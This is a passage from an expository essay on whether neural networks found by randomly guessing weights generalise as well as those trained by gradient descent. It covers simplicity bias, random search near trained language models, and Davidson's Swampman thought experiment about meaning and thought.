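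Their "guess and check" method draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, runs the network on the training examples, and discards the network unless it gets all of them right. When a network passes, the researchers test it on new examples. According to their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they used LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights. The task was to distinguish two kinds of handwritten digit from the MNIST collection, or two kinds of small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, using 2 to 32 training examples. The networks found by guessing were about as accurate on new images as those trained by gradient descent.

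Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the experiment in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and reported results for the digits 0 and 7. They collected 2,000 networks by drawing weights at random and 2,000 by gradient descent, all of which fitted the same 16 images, and tested them on 2,008 other images. The random networks classified 82.8% of these correctly on average, compared with 83.6% for the networks trained by gradient descent from weights drawn in the same way.

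The 82.8% score is remarkable compared with labelling by coin toss. Coin tosses match 16 two-way labels once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 labels once in about 4.3 billion. But tosses that happen to match the training labels are no better than any others at labelling new images, so they would get about half of the 2,008 right, and seldom more than three percentage points above or below that. The chance of tosses scoring 82.8% is about 1 in 2^680, which corresponds to 680 bits of information, and the 16 training labels supply at most 16 bits. The rest must come from the architecture, which is the fixed way a network combines its inputs and weights, and from the fact that handwritten 7s look much alike.

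Peleg and Hein found random networks that correctly classified all 128 training images of the digits 0 and 7. Guessing each label by coin toss would get all 128 right about once in 3 × 10^38 tries.

### A bias toward simple functions

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) examines which functions networks with random weights tend to compute, in a case small enough to analyse. Each network takes a string of seven bits and answers 0 or 1. There are 128 such strings, so a function can be written as a list of 128 answers, and there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible functions. If random weights made every function equally likely, 100 million draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice.

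The probability of drawing a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which Mingard and colleagues measured by how well its string of answers compresses. Even in a version of the network with an unusually weak bias toward simple functions, they estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. Complex functions are far more numerous, because each extra bit of description doubles the number of functions one can describe. In the ordinary version, the bias was strong enough to offset their greater number, so a random draw was about as likely to give a simple function as a complex one.

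Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. A learner that picks at random among all 2^64 functions that fit the training inputs does no better than chance on the test inputs. The networks did much better when the function they had to learn was simple. Starting from more widely spread weights weakened the bias toward simple functions, and the networks then still fitted the training inputs but made more mistakes on the test inputs. This is good evidence that the bias was responsible for the networks' success, which the earlier studies could not test well because they could not vary the bias much.

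*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarises a general argument for why such a bias helps. Suppose each draw has a one in a million chance of giving the correct function, and every other function is wrong on at least 20% of inputs. A wrong function then fits all 100 examples in a training set with probability at most 0.8^100, or about 2 × 10^−10, so a network that fits them all is about 5,000 times as likely to be correct as wrong. But if the correct function came up only once in 10^38 draws, almost every network that fit the examples would be wrong, because even functions that are wrong on half of all inputs would fit them about once in 10^30 tries.

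Simple functions are common because many settings of the weights produce the same simple function. A large network can contain a small one in many places, and the leftover weights often make little difference. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, use this to prove that if some small network explains the data, a large network drawn at random from those that fit will probably generalise, given enough examples. Doubling the large network's width roughly quadruples its number of weights but only about doubles the number of examples the result requires. They call this random draw the "dumbest possible" learning rule and note that it is infeasible to run.

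The bias toward simple functions helps only if the true function is also simple. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that the bias would probably do harm on data closer to random. Häggström's reply to Dembski relies on a similar condition, because natural selection works only if similar genomes tend to have similar fitness.

### What gradient descent adds

The close match between 82.8% and 83.6% depended on starting gradient descent with weights that were too large. Large weights make a network very confident, so once it labels every training image correctly, its measured error is almost zero and gradient descent has little left to correct. When Peleg and Hein used smaller, standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. The random networks made more than four times as many mistakes, and changing the scale of their weights made no difference because it doesn't change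 which label such a network chooses.

Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with a similar loss, a measure of error that also reflects confidence. They acknowledge in their slides that without this restriction gradient descent "would perform much much better". Peleg and Hein object that Chiang's team also trained its networks badly, and that even the restricted comparison is therefore misleading.

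Peleg and Hein also took random networks that already fitted all 16 images and trained them further by gradient descent. Their average accuracy on new images rose from 82.5% to 95%. Since the networks fitted the training images both before and after, gradient descent must favour some of the fitting networks over others. Widening the network also improved the results of gradient descent but hardly affected those of guessing.

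Theoretical results are also mixed. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, analysed a simplified kind of network that reconstructs a table of numbers from a few measurements. They proved that as certain networks of this kind get wider, guess and check becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data, but as others get deeper, it becomes almost perfect.

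All these experiments used tiny training sets, because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. Most of Peleg and Hein's comparisons stopped at 32 digits or 24 photographs. With ten classes instead of two, random labelling would match 600 examples once in 10^600 tries. Pakman and colleagues handled 600 examples by using the Wang–Landau algorithm, a technique from statistical physics, instead of guessing. They restricted each weight to +1 or −1 and estimated how many of the networks that fit the examples have each level of accuracy on new images. The table shows the most common accuracy for a network with 75,958 weights, along with the accuracy that gradient descent reached.

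| Training examples | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows. This could explain why another group, which used larger training sets, found that typical networks that fit the training data often did as well as trained ones. But the advantage shrinks partly because both methods are approaching 100% accuracy. On the digits, the random networks made 1.7 times as many mistakes as the trained ones with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On pictures of clothing, the ratio did fall, from 1.7 to 1.4.

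Larger networks offer only indirect evidence. Researchers have trained networks on deliberately wrong labels and measured the size of the surrounding region of weights that produce similar behavior. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that these regions were much smaller than those around networks trained on correct labels. The volume hypothesis predicts this difference, but the result does not show that a random draw would match gradient descent.

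### Random search near a trained model

Nobody could find a large language model by guessing all its weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, asked whether guessing works if one starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. Their method, RandOpt, has three steps:

1. Make several thousand copies of the model, and add a small random amount to every weight in each copy.
2. Test all the copies on a small set of problems and keep the best, usually 50.
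3. Give each new problem to all 50 and take the most common answer.

On models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat standard training methods, including GRPO, for the same amount of training computation. It also raised one model's accuracy at answering questions about photographs from 56.6% to 69.0%. Altered copies that did better on one task tended to do worse on others.

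The main comparison gave RandOpt an advantage, because its 50 copies voted on each answer while the models trained by GRPO answered once. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, a quick run of RandOpt with 2,000 copies scored 70%, but the standard methods reached about 79% when they could also use voting. RandOpt was much less effective when it used only its best copy.

Almost all of the ability came from the earlier training. When Gan and Isola applied the same method to untrained networks, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. The method also did not help GPT-2, a small trained model. Choosing 50 copies out of 5,000 adds at most about 400 bits (50 bytes) of information to a model with billions of weights. So little information can make a large difference only if training has left many useful variants close to the trained weights.

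Some of the improvement was also superficial. On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, 19.0% of test questions were first marked wrong and then marked right only because the new answer was in the format the checker required. On another 12.3%, the original answer was wrong and the new one was correct. Gan and Isola found a similar mixture in GRPO's gains.

Changing the weights may not be necessary. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the gains, then left the model unchanged and added random amounts to the scores it gives to possible next tokens. Each variant was therefore slightly more likely to choose some tokens than the original was. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as changing all the weights. Dufour and colleagues conclude that varied outputs, selection and voting are enough to explain the improvement.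 On this account, RandOpt is less like guess and check than like repeated sampling from a model that can already solve many of the problems.

### Swampman

A network found by guess and check is a fixed calculation that gives the same image the same label every time. The educated monkey, by contrast, picks each letter by chance, using probabilities that come from a long history of human writing. A random origin is therefore no reason to expect random behaviour, but some philosophers think it rules out thought.

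The best-known case is Swampman, from the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1987 essay *Knowing One's Own Mind*. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

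Davidson nevertheless thought there was one. In the passage, which Millikan (1996) quotes in *On Swampkinds*, he says the replica cannot recognise his friends because it never met them. He adds that he does not see how it could mean anything by the sounds it makes, or have any thoughts. This is a strong form of externalism, in which thoughts as well as words get their content partly from past dealings with the world.

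Davidson's answer is most convincing for recognition and memory. To remember your father, you must have met him, and no arrangement of molecules can make it true that you did. His answer is harder to accept for thought in general. If someone asked Swampman to multiply 17 by 24, he would write out the steps, notice any slip, and arrive at 408. Anyone who denies that he is thinking about numbers needs to explain why the past matters to arithmetic as it does to memory.

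One such reason comes from teleosemantics, the theory that a mental state represents something because of its biological function and the history of selection behind it. On this view, Swampman's brain states represent nothing, since evolution did not select them for anything. Critics treat this as an objection to the theory. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, reports that several defenders, including Millikan, reply that Swampman is fictitious and the theory concerns only real organisms. Similarly, the discovery that water is H2O does not have to account for an imaginary liquid that looks the same. The reply is reasonable if the theory aims to explain how representation works in animals, but imaginary cases count if it aims to say what representation *is*. Block relied on such a case when he argued from a lookup machine that nobody could build.

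Other philosophers reject Davidson's verdict. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls them "Swampman intuitionists" because they find it intuitive that the duplicate would have states with content. The paper proposes a compromise in which Swampman's states can come to have content, but only if they depend on structures that persist for a reason that gives those structures a function. On this proposal, a structure in his brain that persists because it keeps him from walking into chairs could come to represent chairs, even though it first arose by accident.

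Chance produced a guess-and-check network's weights, as it produced Swampman, but the selector kept the network because it labelled 16 images correctly. Under a theory based on selection, the network might therefore have the function of telling 0s from 7s. Its history of selection would be very limited, since the selector accepted or rejected the whole network at once and never tested its parts separately. A language model has a much richer history. Its weights usually start out random too, but gradient descent then adjusts them many thousands of times according to how well they predict text that people wrote. Someone who agrees with Davidson about Swampman can therefore still hold that a language model's words have meaning.

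If understanding means grasping why one's methods work, much of the evidence for it is what a system can do now. Swampman could explain a proof, answer objections and adapt the proof to a new problem as well as Davidson could. To deny that Swampman understands the proof, Davidson has to say that these apparent explanations mean nothing. The digit classifier gives no explanations, and the same network would give none if it were trained by gradient descent.
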